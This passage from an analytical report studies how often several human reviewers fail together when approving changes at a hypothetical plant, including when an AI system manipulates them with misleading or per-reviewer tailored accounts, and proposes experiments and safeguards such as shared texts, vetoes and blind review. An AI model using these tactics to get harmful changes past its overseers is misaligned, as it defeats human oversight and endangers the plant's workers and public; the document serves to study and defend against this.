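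There is a precedent for something in between. DeepMind's safety case used eleven tests of whether its model understood its own situation well enough to scheme. The review team found that nine of them tested essentially the same ability, so it counted the eleven as about three.

Partial credit seems right when someone has evidence for how much to give. The review team could justify its "three" because it had looked at what each test required. The plant would need to show that people who receive the same false account don't all believe it. It could then replace the single 0.1 with the joint miss rate it had found. Until then, one credit is a sensible default, because the company claiming the protection should have to prove it. The uncredited reviewers should stay on the diagram, and removing one should need the same approval as removing a credited barrier, since the plant doesn't yet know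 how much they contribute.

One credit may also be too generous, because the 0.1 assumes mostly honest accounts. If the AI system can attach a misleading account to every harmful proposal, and each of the five people then misses 80% of those proposals, about three serious outcomes a year get through, compared with one under the rule. The rule probably errs on the side of caution for a source that is sometimes mistaken, but if the source may be manipulating people, the plant has to test the 0.1 before relying on even one credit.

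## Measuring whether reviewers fail together

To test its 0.1 for each reviewer and its 1 in 1,000 for three approvers, the plant needs changes that it knows to be harmful and a record of how each reviewer judged each one. Suppose the operator and the engineer separately review the same 1,000 harmful test changes:

| | Engineer catches it | Engineer misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator catches it | 830 | 70 |
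| Operator misses it | 70 | 30 |

Each of them misses 100 changes, or 10%. Four measures describe how far they fail together.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Joint miss rate | 30 / 1,000 | 3% |
| Ratio to the product of the individual rates | 3% / (10% × 10%) | 3 |
| Conditional miss rate (the engineer's, when the operator has missed) | 30 / 100 | 30% |
| Pairwise correlation | (0.03 − 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.9) | 0.22 |

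(The last denominator is simple because both miss rates are equal. If they are q₁ and q₂, it is the square root of q₁(1 − q₁)q₂(1 − q₂).)

The plant needs the joint miss rate for its risk calculation. The ratio is easier to understand, but its maximum depends on how often the reviewers fail. Two reviewers who each miss 10% can have a ratio as high as 10. Two who each miss 80% can't exceed 1.25, even if they always fail on the same cases, so a ratio close to 1 doesn't necessarily rule out reviewers failing together.

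*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports how often real people were wrong together, using 497 resolved questions answered by 6,608 forecasters in the Good Judgment Project. In trios from the most accurate tenth of forecasters, all three members were wrong on 2.95% of questions, about 20 times the 0.15% expected if their errors were independent. That 0.15% corresponds to each person missing about 11% of questions, so these forecasters were about as accurate as the plant's approvers are supposed to be.

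### Why agreement is the wrong thing to measure

Researchers who compare reviewers often report Cohen's kappa, which measures how much more two people agree than they would by chance. If pₒ is the share of cases on which they agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance,

kappa = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Suppose the operator and the engineer review 1,000 ordinary proposals, 20 of which are harmful. Both approve 960, both refuse 20, and they split on the other 20, with each refusing 10. They agree on 98% of proposals. Because each approves 97%, they would agree on 94.2% by chance alone (0.97² + 0.03²). This gives a kappa of about 0.66, which many researchers would call substantial agreement.

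But kappa is 0.66 whether the 20 harmful changes are the 20 that both reviewers refused or are all among the 960 that both approved. The joint miss rate is zero in the first case and 100% in the second. Nearly all the agreement comes from sound proposals that were easy to approve, and kappa doesn't depend on which verdicts were wrong.

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), three reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics judged each of 40 data analyses. The paper reports an average agreement of 0.30 on AC1, a relative of kappa. Measuring agreement was reasonable for checking an AI reviewer against human ones, which was the paper's purpose. But the paper used the human verdicts as the standard for whether an analysis was sound, so nobody can work out how often all three reviewers missed a real error.

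Limiting the test to harmful changes removes most of this problem, but easy cases can still distort some measures. Suppose the plant uses 100 subtle changes, and each reviewer independently misses half of them. They both miss the same 25, so the ratio is 1 and the correlation is zero. The plant then adds 900 blatant changes that nobody misses. The ratio rises to 10 and the correlation to 0.47, although the reviewers are behaving as before. The conditional miss rate stays at 50%. Sasahara and colleagues similarly warn that analysts studying panels of AI advisers should allow for easy questions and unequal accuracy before treating a departure from independence as evidence that the advisers depend on one another.

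Asking reviewers how sure they are wouldn't help much. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced hidden defects, and they were often highly confident when they missed one. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. A test should therefore record each reviewer's verdict and what they looked at, since two people may miss the same defect for different reasons.

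### An estimate from a reactor simulator

Nuclear engineers have started to collect data on this. Hamza writes in *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events* that work on dependence has moved slowly since THERP. Yang and Park are unusual in trying to estimate THERP's degree of dependence, *a*, from experiments.

In THERP, a person who has failed one action fails the next with probability a + (1 − a)k, where k is the basic error probability. If w people fail the first action in an experiment and m of them also fail the second, the observed probability is m/w. Setting the two equal and solving for *a* gives

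a = (m − wk) / (w(1 − k))

Yang and Park set any negative result to zero, where THERP's scale starts.

Their data come from student operators who used a simplified simulator to raise a reactor from 2% to 50% power. They report results for eight pairs of actions, including this one:

| Pair of procedure steps | Failed both (m) | Trials | First failure rate | Joint failure rate | Conditional failure rate | a |
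|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3.2, then 8.3 | 1 | 15 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 49.95% |

A first failure rate of 0.13 in 15 trials means w is 2. Yang and Park assume that k is 0.001, which gives (1 − 0.002) / (2 × 0.999), or 0.4995. This is almost exactly THERP's "high" level, but the estimate rests on two students, one of whom failed again. With one failure out of two, the 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 99%, which covers nearly the whole scale.

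None of the eight pairs has more than two joint failures. In two rows, the published rates imply that a fractional number of students failed the first action (3.75 in one and 1.875 in the other), probably because the first failure rate came from 16 trials and the joint rate from 15. This mismatch makes little difference to the result.

The assumed k could matter more. Yang and Park took 0.001 from another reliability method because every action in their data might already be affected by earlier ones. But students on an unfamiliar simulator probably fail more often than 1 time in 1,000. In another row, five students failed the first action and one of them failed the second, which gives an *a* of 20%. If students would fail the second action 20% of the time regardless of how they did on the first, *a* would be zero.

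Yang and Park also looked for conditions associated with dependence. Their estimates of dependence were about 26 percentage points lower when the two actions used different windows of the control display, which fits the idea that a shared display links errors. The estimates were 28 points higher when the actions called for different kinds of mental work, which is harder to explain. They call all of this preliminary. The study covers a single scenario, and they used students because professional operators rarely made errors on such a simple simulator.

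These numbers are also hard for the plant to use because each student performed both actions. A student who is tired or badly prepared may fail both, so *a* partly reflects differences between students. The operator and the engineer are separate people, so for them the formula should count cases. In the test with 1,000 harmful changes, w is 100, m is 30 and k is 0.1, so *a* is 0.22, the same as the correlation.

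The engineer's k must come from the same conditions as w and m. Suppose a misleading account makes each reviewer miss half of all harmful changes, independently. The engineer then misses half of what the operator missed. With the correct k of 0.5, the formula gives an *a* of zero. If the analyst instead uses the 0.1 from an honest audit, it gives 0.44, and the analyst wrongly reports strong dependence.

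### An experiment for pairs of reviewers

A better experiment would give trained reviewers cases with known answers. Engineers with no other role in the experiment could write several hundred harmful changes to the settings of a fictional plant, along with many more sound ones, so that a reviewer couldn't do well by refusing everything. Two reviewers would judge each proposal without discussing it. The researchers would assign pairs at random to four conditions.

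| | Shared information | Separate information |
|---|---|---|
| Honest source | Both read the AI system's accurate account | One reads that account, the other works from plant records |
| Manipulating source | Both read an account written to win approval | One reads that account, the other works from plant records |

The honest conditions are necessary because sharing an AI system doesn't always make people's errors more alike. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) simulated committees from the verdicts of people who had separately diagnosed cancer cases. Without AI help, the committees were right 70.5% of the time, 5.1 percentage points less than if the members' errors had been independent. With AI help during the task, they were right 82.6% of the time, and the shortfall was 2.3 points. More accurate committees have less room for a shortfall, but the study also found that the remaining errors were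 more varied. If an experiment included only a manipulating source, researchers could not separate the harm done by manipulation from the ordinary effect of using AI.

The experiment also has to separate two reasons why a pair might fail together. The case may be hard for everyone, or the particular account that both people read may be misleading. The researchers can tell these apart by having the AI system write a new account for every pair. Two reviewers from different pairs will then have judged the same case after reading different accounts. Comparing them with reviewers from the same pair shows how much the shared account adds. These invented results are for the two conditions with shared information:

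| | Honest source | Manipulating source |
|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer misses | 10% | 18% |
| Both miss, if independent | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| Both miss the same case after reading different accounts | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| Both miss the same case after reading the same account | 2.2% | 8.0% |

With the honest source, hard cases add 1 point to the joint miss rate and the shared account adds almost nothing. With the manipulating source, hard cases add 1.8 points and the shared account adds 3. The rest of the increase in the joint miss rate comes from each reviewer missing more cases.

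If the AI system uses the same misleading argument for a case every time, its accounts will hardly differ, and the effect of its manipulation will look like the difficulty of the case itself. The honest condition guards against this mistake, because if reviewers usually catch a case after an honest account and usually miss it after a manipulative one, the manipulative account is making it hard.

*Smart Alone, Blind Together* makes a similar comparison among the forecasters, adjusting for how hard each question was and how accurate each person was. Pairs from the same team were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams, and trios 1.21 times as often. Team members could see one another's forecasts. Forecasters who had only received the same training shared no extra errors. The excess among teammates is small, but nobody had designed the teams' information to mislead them.

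### What panels of AI judges can teach about method

Researchers who study AI judges (language models that grade answers) also have to separate the effect of hard questions from other causes of shared errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had already answered each question, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, while fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

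To control for question difficulty, Kohli sorted the questions by how much the human annotators had disagreed, then shuffled each model's errors among questions of similar difficulty. Shuffling preserves each model's error rate and the effect of difficulty but breaks any other link between the models' errors. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty, measured this way, explained only a small part of the original correlation.

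An experimenter could shuffle human reviewers' misses in the same way, but the result depends on how well the groups sort cases by difficulty. When Kohli used ten groups instead of three, the share of the panel's accuracy shortfall he could attribute to difficulty rose from 6.8% to 13.5%. Questions that people find easy may be hard for language models, so at the plant, the best measure of a case's difficulty would be how often similar reviewers miss it after reading an honest account.

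Kohli's data also show that calculating the number of effective voters can't replace counting joint misses. The nine judges are equivalent to 2.18 effective voters. At the judges' average error rate of 32%, that number predicts that all nine would be wrong on about 86 questions, but they were all wrong on 51. These figures don't show how often human reviewers fail together, because people and language models make mistakes for different reasons.

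### About 770 pairs per condition

Joint misses are rare, so the experiment has to be large. Suppose the researchers want to tell a joint miss rate of 1% from one of 3%. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm in a two-sided test and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The usual approximation for the number of pairs in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.01 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.97] / (0.03 − 0.01)² ≈ 765

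A common variant gives 768, so about 770 is a reasonable target. The researchers would then expect roughly 8 joint misses in one condition and 23 in the other.

If each pair judged only one harmful change, the four conditions would need 3,080 pairs, or 6,160 reviewers. Recruiting that many crowd workers is feasible, since Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 people, but few industries could spare so many trained engineers.

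The experiment needs fewer people if each pair reviews several harmful changes. Results from the same pair will tend to resemble each other, so 20 changes reviewed by one pair provide less information than 20 changes each reviewed by a different pair. If the correlation between a pair's results is 0.05, the researchers need 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95, times as many reviews as they would if the results were independent. That is about 1,500 reviews per condition, which 75 pairs could provide by reviewing 20 changes each. The whole experiment would then take 600 reviewers.

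The number of sound proposals is harder to choose. If one proposal in five is harmful, each reviewer reads 100 proposals, but finding harmful ones so often may make reviewers more suspicious than they would be at work. If one in 100 is harmful, which is more realistic, each reviewer would have to read 2,000.

Some questions need still larger samples. To find out whether separate information weakens a manipulating source, the researchers must compare the effect of manipulation when reviewers share information with its effect when their information is separate. If the joint miss rate is 3% when a manipulating source informs both reviewers and 1% in the other three conditions, they need about 1,150 pairs in each of the four conditions. Supporting the plant's original claim of 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trios without a joint miss, the same as the number of proposals needed for a clean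 record.

A large difference takes fewer people to detect. The researchers could detect a rise from 1% to 8% with about 135 pairs in each condition. A company with a limited budget could start by looking for an effect of that size, as long as it didn't take a negative result to mean that its reviewers were independent.

### The nearest experiments so far

A limited search of research preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that measured how often several human overseers miss the same case while an AI system deliberately manipulates them. The search did not cover medical, aviation or military journals, which may contain such a study. But *Position* (2025), a paper on attacks against people who use AI advice, lists groups of decision makers as a subject for future research.

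The closest experiment is in *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025). Twenty-five teams of three university students played 25 rounds of a trivia game with an AI assistant. The students answered alone, saw the assistant's answer, discussed the question, and then each divided points among their teammates and the assistant according to whom they trusted. The team scored the points given to whoever was right. For the first ten rounds the assistant was correct 75% of the time. After that it timed its lies to lower the team's score, and it lied by agreeing with the most accurate player whenever that player was wrong.

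The attack lowered the teams' scores, but the paper doesn't report how often all three students put most of their points on a wrong answer. Musaffar and colleagues recorded how each student divided the points, so this could still be calculated. The 25 teams each played 15 rounds under attack, which gives 375 rounds, though rounds played by the same team are not independent. The students also learned the right answer after every round and gradually trusted the assistant less, whereas a plant's approvers may wait months to find out that they were wrong.

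Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, tested 17 people separately in a virtual reality task. Each watched a landscape from a simulated drone and decided whether objects on the ground were targets, while an AI cue coloured the sight red or blue. The researchers then combined their answers to simulate teams. In poor light, when the cue was wrong, individuals were right 43.5% of the time on average, and the majority vote in teams of eight was right 42.6% of the time.

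The wrong cues misled people, but these figures don't show how strongly their errors were linked. If eight people were each right 43.5% of the time and erred independently, with ties split evenly, their majority would be right only about 36% of the time. When each person is wrong more often than right, shared errors can make the majority right more often than independent errors would. To say anything about a chain of vetoes, Baker and colleagues would have to report how often all eight were wrong.

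### Consent, and a source that isn't trying its hardest

An experiment like this has to deceive people, which creates ethical problems that also affect the results. Akbulut and colleagues worked under an ethics committee chaired by independent academics. They used invented charities, funds and supplements, and afterwards debriefed everyone with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz. In the policy study, they barred participants from leaving the browser window so nobody could look up the charities. An experiment with safety reviewers couldn't use that rule, because looking things up elsewhere is one of the defences it would be testing. The fictional plant would need its own records, and perhaps a laboratory that reviewers could phone.

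Reviewers who know that the next account may be a lie will read it more carefully than usual. One compromise is to ask for general consent well in advance, as Dror and colleagues did with their fingerprint experts. Employees may find it hard to refuse a request from their employer, so someone outside the company should collect the consent forms and withhold individual results from managers. The debriefing should correct each false claim before reviewers return to work, because an engineer who still believes a made-up story about temperature probes could act on it at a real plant. Debriefed reviewers will, however, be more suspicious in any later test.

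The manipulating source may also be weaker in the test than in real use. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that their model's built-in safety restrictions made it less engaging on health, where it had the least effect. Baker and colleagues used cues that did not adjust to the person. Musaffar and colleagues built two versions of their lying assistant. One predicted the students' trust with a model from psychology, and the fall in scores could have been chance (p = 0.12). The other learned from data on earlier players and lowered scores significantly. A company that tested its teams against only the first version might have concluded that they were safe.

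A deployed AI system could also have months to learn what each approver accepts, while the test might last an afternoon. Researchers can partly compensate by letting the test source see each verdict and revise its approach, then plotting the joint miss rate after each round. If the rate is still rising when the experiment ends, the final rate is a lower bound on what that source could achieve. A low rate is much less reassuring if the source never adapts.

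## Whether diverse reviewers help against a persuader that adapts to each of them

A source that adapts also weakens a common remedy for shared errors, picking reviewers who differ from one another. The idea is sensible. An operator who puts up with false alarms every night may welcome any argument for fewer of them. An engineer may care more about whether the vessel is strong enough, and a board member elected by the workforce may distrust anything that saves the company money. If people with different training, incentives and loyalties fall for different arguments, one misleading account is unlikely to get past them all.

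Reviewers can differ in background, in the evidence they see, or in their method of reaching a verdict. An operator and an accountant who both read the AI system's summary differ only in background. Two engineers with the same degree differ in evidence if only one has the laboratory's results, and in method if one recalculates the limit while the other searches the records for similar incidents. An organisation chart shows only differences in background, which are the easiest for a manipulating source to overcome.

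Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, ask how far the mathematics of diverse software applies to deliberate attacks. They describe three ways to keep defences from failing together. Separation isolates the defences from common causes of failure. Forced diversity makes them different in the hope that their weaknesses will differ too. Tailored diversity makes each defence strongest against the threats most likely to get through the others. They also note that attackers control the mix of attacks. An AI system that talks to each reviewer can also tailor its attack to that person.

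### Two messages and two reviewers

Suppose the plant's AI system has written two misleading messages about the same harmful change. Message 1 is about false alarms and misleads the operator with probability 0.6 and the engineer with probability 0.1. Message 2 is about the vessel's strength, and the two probabilities are swapped.

If both people must read the same message, either message misleads both of them 0.6 × 0.1, or 6%, of the time. If the system sends each person the message more likely to mislead them, it misleads both 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, of the time. Two operators who read message 1 would also both be misled 36% of the time, so tailoring removes the whole benefit of choosing two different people.

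In all of these cases, the reviewers' errors are statistically independent once the messages are fixed, so an analyst would find no correlation between them.

An earlier audit might have looked even better. If the plant showed both people the same message, picked at random each time, each of them would miss 35% of cases. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 12%, but the actual figure would be only 6%, a correlation of about −0.27. If the AI system then began to hold separate conversations with them, their joint miss rate would rise sixfold. The plant therefore needs to measure the joint miss rate when the source is free to choose what each reviewer reads, because low or even negative correlation is not enough to show that a set of reviewers is safe.

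The advantage of tailoring messages grows with more reviewers. If a third reviewer has a different weak spot from the first two, a single message sent to all three misleads them all 0.6% of the time, while messages tailored to each reviewer mislead them all 21.6% of the time, 36 times as often.

These results depend on how differently people respond to the same message. Tailoring would help the persuader little if a message suited to a reviewer misled them 40% of the time and an unsuited one 30%. Tailored messages would then mislead both reviewers 16% of the time, compared with 12% for a common message that suited only one of them.

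### How much personal information adds

The best-known evidence that tailoring works comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), which tested OpenAI's 2023 model. In the study, 900 participants debated either a person or GPT-4, and some opponents had sociodemographic information about the participant they faced. When the AI and the humans were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive 64.4% of the time (95% confidence interval of about 56% to 72%). The paper also reports this result as an 81% increase in the odds of higher agreement after the debate.

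This figure compares GPT-4 with human debaters, so it includes both the effect of the personal information and any advantage GPT-4 had without it. To isolate the effect of tailoring, researchers have to compare the same AI system with and without personal information.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested personalised persuasion with 76,977 British participants and 19 models, the newest from the first half of 2025. To personalise the messages, they gave the model the participant's initial opinion and reasons, trained it on conversations that came with personal data, or used a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points on a 100-point scale to an effect of 8.5 points, less than other changes they tested, and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

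| Change to the AI system | Points of persuasion added |
|---|---|
| Personal information about the participant | 0.43 |
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.59 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Picking the reply that a second model predicts will persuade best (open models) | 2.32 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

Each additional factual claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points, so knowing about the participant made roughly as much difference as one and a half more claims.

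Both studies used models that companies have since replaced, and research from 2026 is inconclusive. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested appeals for donations. Personalised messages raised more money than generic ones in only one of its two studies, and messages personalised for the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones in both. In their 2026 experiments with newer models, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI was more persuasive than humans on all ten issues, and that its advantage was statistically significant in 45 of 49 subgroups of participants. This suggests that one general approach works on most people, although a consistent advantage over humans doesn't prove that the AI persuaded every group equally.

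*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence for tailoring. In the study, 240 Americans who had invested in shares ranked three drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and ranked them again. The companies were real but anonymous, and no ranking was clearly right. The researchers gave the model a ranking to argue for, regardless of what the participant thought. For half the participants, the model linked each reply to details of their lives, such as their job, income or household. It used the same evidence and sequence of arguments for both halves.

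Of the participants who got the tailored arguments, 59% changed their ranking, compared with 35% of the others. Tailoring also roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 3.4 times. Participants noticed the tailoring and felt more influenced by it, but they did not rate the AI as more trustworthy or more likely to be right. A plant that only asked its reviewers how far they trust the AI system could therefore miss the effect. (Matching the model's style to the participant's personality had no reliable effect.)

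These results conflict less with the 2025 study than they seem to. Participants also rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to invest in each company. Tailoring made almost no difference to these ratings, which moved towards the AI's ranking by 27.6 points with it and 27.4 without. Both experiments found that tailoring adds little on a 100-point scale, but the smaller one also found that it can change which of several close options people put first. Approving a borderline change to an alarm seems more like choosing between close options than rating an opinion. The comparison group's AI also had each participant's initial ranking and reasons, so the experiment measured what further personal details add to an AI that already responds to the individual.

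The difference between these estimates is large for a chain of reviewers. In the earlier example, a misleading account makes each of three independent approvers miss 18% of harmful changes, and all three miss 0.6%. If tailoring strengthens the account's effect by a twentieth, as the 2025 averages would suggest, the share that all three miss barely changes. If tailoring doubles each approver's odds of a miss, each misses 31% and all three miss 3%. Neither experiment tested safety reviewers, so the plant has little basis for choosing between the estimates.

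Even the low estimate is only partly good news for the plant. Hackenburg and colleagues interpret the small effect in their 2025 study as a sign that people respond to the same messages in much the same way. If an operator, an engineer and a board member all respond alike, the AI system gains little by tailoring its arguments, but the plant also gains little by choosing people from different backgrounds. Diversity of background helps only if people respond differently and the AI system can't exploit those differences.

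Experts may differ from one another more than members of the public do. An engineer can spot a false claim about steel that would fool an accountant, and the accountant may be better at spotting one about costs. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites a recent study in which the effect of deceptive AI arguments depended on people's existing views, their knowledge of the topic and how involved they were in it. The experiments also mostly gave the AI only a short profile of each person, not months of their past verdicts.

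### One text for everyone, or separate conversations

If the plant makes the AI system write one text for all the reviewers, the system can't tailor its argument, but everyone gets the same framing. Separate conversations avoid giving everyone the same framing, but they let the system tailor its argument to each reviewer. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, worked out when sharing is harmful for two teams that write separate versions of a program. They extend earlier models of isolated teams by adding common influences that reach both teams, such as a changed deadline or a clarified specification.

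Applied to two reviewers, A and B, with X for the case and M for the message they share, their result is

joint miss rate = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov_X(θ_A, θ_B) + E_X[Cov_M(θ_A, θ_B)]

The first two terms are Littlewood and Miller's formula for reviewers from different pools. The last term is new and measures whether the messages that mislead A also tend to mislead B on the same case. The two-message example has only one case, so the middle term is zero. When both reviewers see the same randomly chosen message, the last term is +0.0625 for two operators, who share a weakness, and −0.0625 for an operator and an engineer.

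Salako and Strigini derive three rules from their model:

1. If two teams work in the same way, replacing a common influence with a separate, equally random one for each team never makes the average result worse.
2. If the teams differ, the same is true as long as the influence helps or hinders both together. If it helps one team when it hinders the other, they should keep sharing it.
3. If using one method for both teams is as good as using another for both, using one of each is at least as good.

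The top two rows of the table apply the first two rules to the two-message example. The bottom two rows go beyond the model because they replace a random message with the most misleading one available.

| Reviewers and message | Both miss if they share a message | Both miss if each has their own |
|---|---|---|
| Two operators, random messages | 18.5% | 12% |
| Operator and engineer, random messages | 6% | 12% |
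| Two operators, source picks the worst | 36% | 36% |
| Operator and engineer, source picks the worst | 6% | 36% |

The advice for an honest source that sometimes words things badly therefore depends on who the reviewers are. Similar people should get separate accounts, and people with opposite weaknesses should share one. Against a manipulating source, separate accounts never help in this calculation, because a source that can send two different messages can also send the same one twice:

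max over m, n of θ_A(m) θ_B(n) ≥ max over m of θ_A(m) θ_B(m)

*N-Variant Systems*, by Cox, Evans and colleagues, describes a close parallel in computer security, a system that runs several variants of a program on the same input and watches for any divergence between them. An attacker then has to compromise every variant with one input, which is difficult if the designers have built the variants so that no input works on all of them. The plant can't design its staff that way, and some arguments may well fool everyone. But if every reviewer reads the same text, the AI system has to look for such an argument instead of using the best one for each person.

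Giving all reviewers the same text also removes the extra persuasion that conversation adds. In the 2025 study, a 200-word message moved people by 6 to 7 points, and a conversation moved them by about 3 points more. A shared text also makes contradictions easier to spot. If the system talks to reviewers separately, and tells the operator that a temperature probe reads too high but tells the board that it works perfectly, neither will notice unless they compare what they were told.

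A long text could undo much of this, because the AI system could put message 1 and message 2 in the same document. If each reviewer were persuaded by the part that suited them and skipped the rest, the joint miss rate would go back to 36%. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason why making more claims is more persuasive, since each person is then more likely to meet the argument they find most convincing. The plant should therefore require every reviewer to read the same text and also limit its length.

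Reviewers who are given a fixed text also need a way to ask questions. They could submit them in writing, with each question and its answer going to everyone. Salako and Strigini describe a drawback of this in software projects, where an answer to one team's question can spread that team's view of the problem to the other. They nevertheless reject the idea that teams must be either completely isolated or not diverse at all. Their example of this idea is the Boeing 777, whose designers decided against diverse application software because they thought isolating the teams would impede communication. Sharing questions would cause a plant's reviewers to lose some independence, but they would understand the change better.

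### Different stories about the same change

Differences in reviewers' methods help more than differences in their backgrounds. The AI system can give an engineer one argument and an operator another, but both are reviewing the same change, so that change has to get past both of their methods.

Suppose the engineer checks every proposal by recalculating pressures, and misses 2% of harmful changes to strength limits but 50% of harmful changes to response times. The operator runs a timed drill, and misses 40% of the strength changes but only 10% of the timing changes. If their errors are otherwise independent, 0.8% of the strength changes and 5% of the timing changes get past both. A source that has these error rates will send only timing changes, and 5% will get through. If both people recalculated pressures instead, 25% would get through.

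Littlewood and Strigini recommend testing defences separately on each type of attack for this reason. They also point out that, for any type of attack, the chance that two defences both fail can't exceed the failure rate of the better one. If the drill misses 10% of timing changes whatever anyone says beforehand, no argument to the engineer can raise the share that both the drill and the engineer miss above 10%, however closely their errors are linked.

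That limit holds only if the operator runs the drill. A persuasive source could say that last month's drill is recent enough, or suggest an easier test. The plant should make the drill compulsory and record its result before the operator reads any argument for the change. It could also make each reviewer's method harder to anticipate. Salako and Strigini suggest adjusting one team's process during a project to keep it as different as possible from the other's. At the plant, a manager could draw the methods by lot after the AI system has submitted its text, and never give two reviewers the same one.

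Hiding the reviewers' identities may help too. If the plant draws two reviewers from a pool that is half operators and half engineers, and the AI system doesn't know who they are, either message misleads each of them 35% of the time on average. Both then miss the change about 12% of the time instead of 36%. The finding on donations suggests that a message tailored to the wrong reviewer could persuade less than a generic one, which gives the AI system another reason not to tailor. But a plant with one process engineer can't hide who will check the pressures, and in a conversation, people tend to reveal their role with their first technical question.

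The manipulating AI may be unable to reach some people at all. Hackenburg and colleagues note that even a highly persuasive AI may fail to reach its targets, because login and verification systems control access to many channels. A reviewer who works from plant records at another site and has no account on the AI system gives it very little to adapt to. The AI could still try to reach that person through a colleague.

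A reviewer who is hard to persuade gives much more protection with a veto than with one vote among several. Suppose tailored messages mislead the operator and the engineer 60% of the time each, while a third reviewer relies on a physical test that misses 10% of harmful changes, and the three err independently. If any reviewer can veto a harmful change, it gets through 3.6% of the time. If two approvals out of three are enough, it gets through 41% of the time, because the persuader can ignore the third reviewer and concentrate on the other two.

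Vetoes are dangerous when the harm comes from doing nothing. If an engineer wants to lower the pressure alarm from 9.5 bar back to the safe 8 bar, and all three people must agree, the AI system has to mislead only one of them to block the change. With the same probabilities, it would succeed 86% of the time. The plant should therefore give every reviewer a veto over changes that weaken a protection, but let any one of them restore the last setting that passed a full safety analysis.

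## Separating information and blinding reviewers

A veto protects the plant only if its holder can tell that a change is harmful. Information separation gives reviewers evidence by different routes, so no single source supplies all of them. In blind review, the reviewer does not know the earlier verdicts or the argument for them. Forensic laboratories, breast screening programmes and airlines have used both kinds of measures for years, with mixed results.

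### Readings that the AI system can't change

The plant can give one reviewer evidence from an instrument that the AI system can't alter, such as a pressure gauge wired to its own recorder. If an engineer reads that recorder directly, the reviewers no longer all depend on the information the system exports, so the system can't hide a bad reading from all of them by leaving it out of the summary.

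Giving the engineer direct access to raw gauge data requires wiring, calibration and someone with the time and skill to interpret it. A faulty gauge still misleads everyone who relies on it. Gauges also record only what has already happened, so if a new alarm limit is dangerous only with a catalyst the plant has never used, even a perfect record of last year would not reveal the danger. The engineer also has to find the relevant week without the AI system's help, because asking the system to pick the week would let it select the evidence again.

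A fixed reference limit, such as the highest alarm setting that the original safety analysis allows, stops the reviewers from drifting together. But it also makes the plant refuse some changes that are sound, and it doesn't prevent harm that occurs within the limit.

### Looking before reading the argument

Forensic examiners often compare a poor trace from a crime scene with a clear sample from a suspect, and the clear sample can affect what they see in the trace. *Sequential Unmasking*, a 2008 letter about DNA evidence, proposed that examiners analyse and document the crime scene evidence before seeing the suspect's sample. *Context Management Toolbox* (2015) developed this into linear sequential unmasking, which also limits how far examiners may revise their first findings and has them state how confident they were in them. In the Mayfield case, a record of the first findings would have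 shown which features the examiner found only after looking at Mayfield's print.

Sequential unmasking delays relevant information but doesn't withhold it for good. It mainly prevents shared framing, because reviewers commit to their own reading of the facts before anyone offers them one. Somebody has to decide what to release and when, which takes time. If the AI system made those decisions, it would still be framing the facts.

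Laboratories can adopt sequential unmasking without much equipment. *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025), from CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, offers a worksheet for an expanded version. But the evidence for sequential unmasking comes mostly from experiments showing that context misleads examiners. A count of the errors the method has prevented in casework would be stronger evidence.

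### Checking a match without knowing the answer

In many firearms laboratories, a second examiner verifies the first one's conclusion about whether a particular gun fired a bullet, usually knowing what that conclusion was. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, call this worse than ineffective because it gives the impression that two people reached the same answer independently. They mention an examiner who wrongly matched bullets in a 2023 proficiency test and whose colleague verified the match without discussion. According to Scientific American, another firearms examiner testified that in more than 50 years he had never seen a second examiner disagree with the first.

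Blind verification hides the first examiner's conclusion from the second. Scurich and Albright know of only one study that has tested verification in firearms work, *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison*. Examiners disagreed about the strength of the evidence in 42.3% of conclusions when the second examiner was blind, and in 12.5% when the second examiner knew the first conclusion. Higher-status examiners' conclusions also had about 2.5 times the odds of becoming the final one.

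The gap suggests that much of the usual agreement comes from reviewers knowing the first answer. It doesn't show that blinding made the laboratory more accurate, because nobody knew the truth in these real cases, and two people who were guessing would also disagree often.

In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, which used prints with known answers, examiners wrongly declared 8.8% of matching pairs to be from different fingers. The study estimates that a second examiner working separately would repeat 19% of those errors. If the two examiners' errors were unrelated, the repeat rate would be about 8.8%. At the estimated 19%, both examiners would miss roughly 1.7% of matching pairs, compared with 0.8% if their errors were unrelated. In THERP's formula, *a* is about 0.11, between "low" and "moderate" dependence, even though neither examiner knows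 what the other decided.

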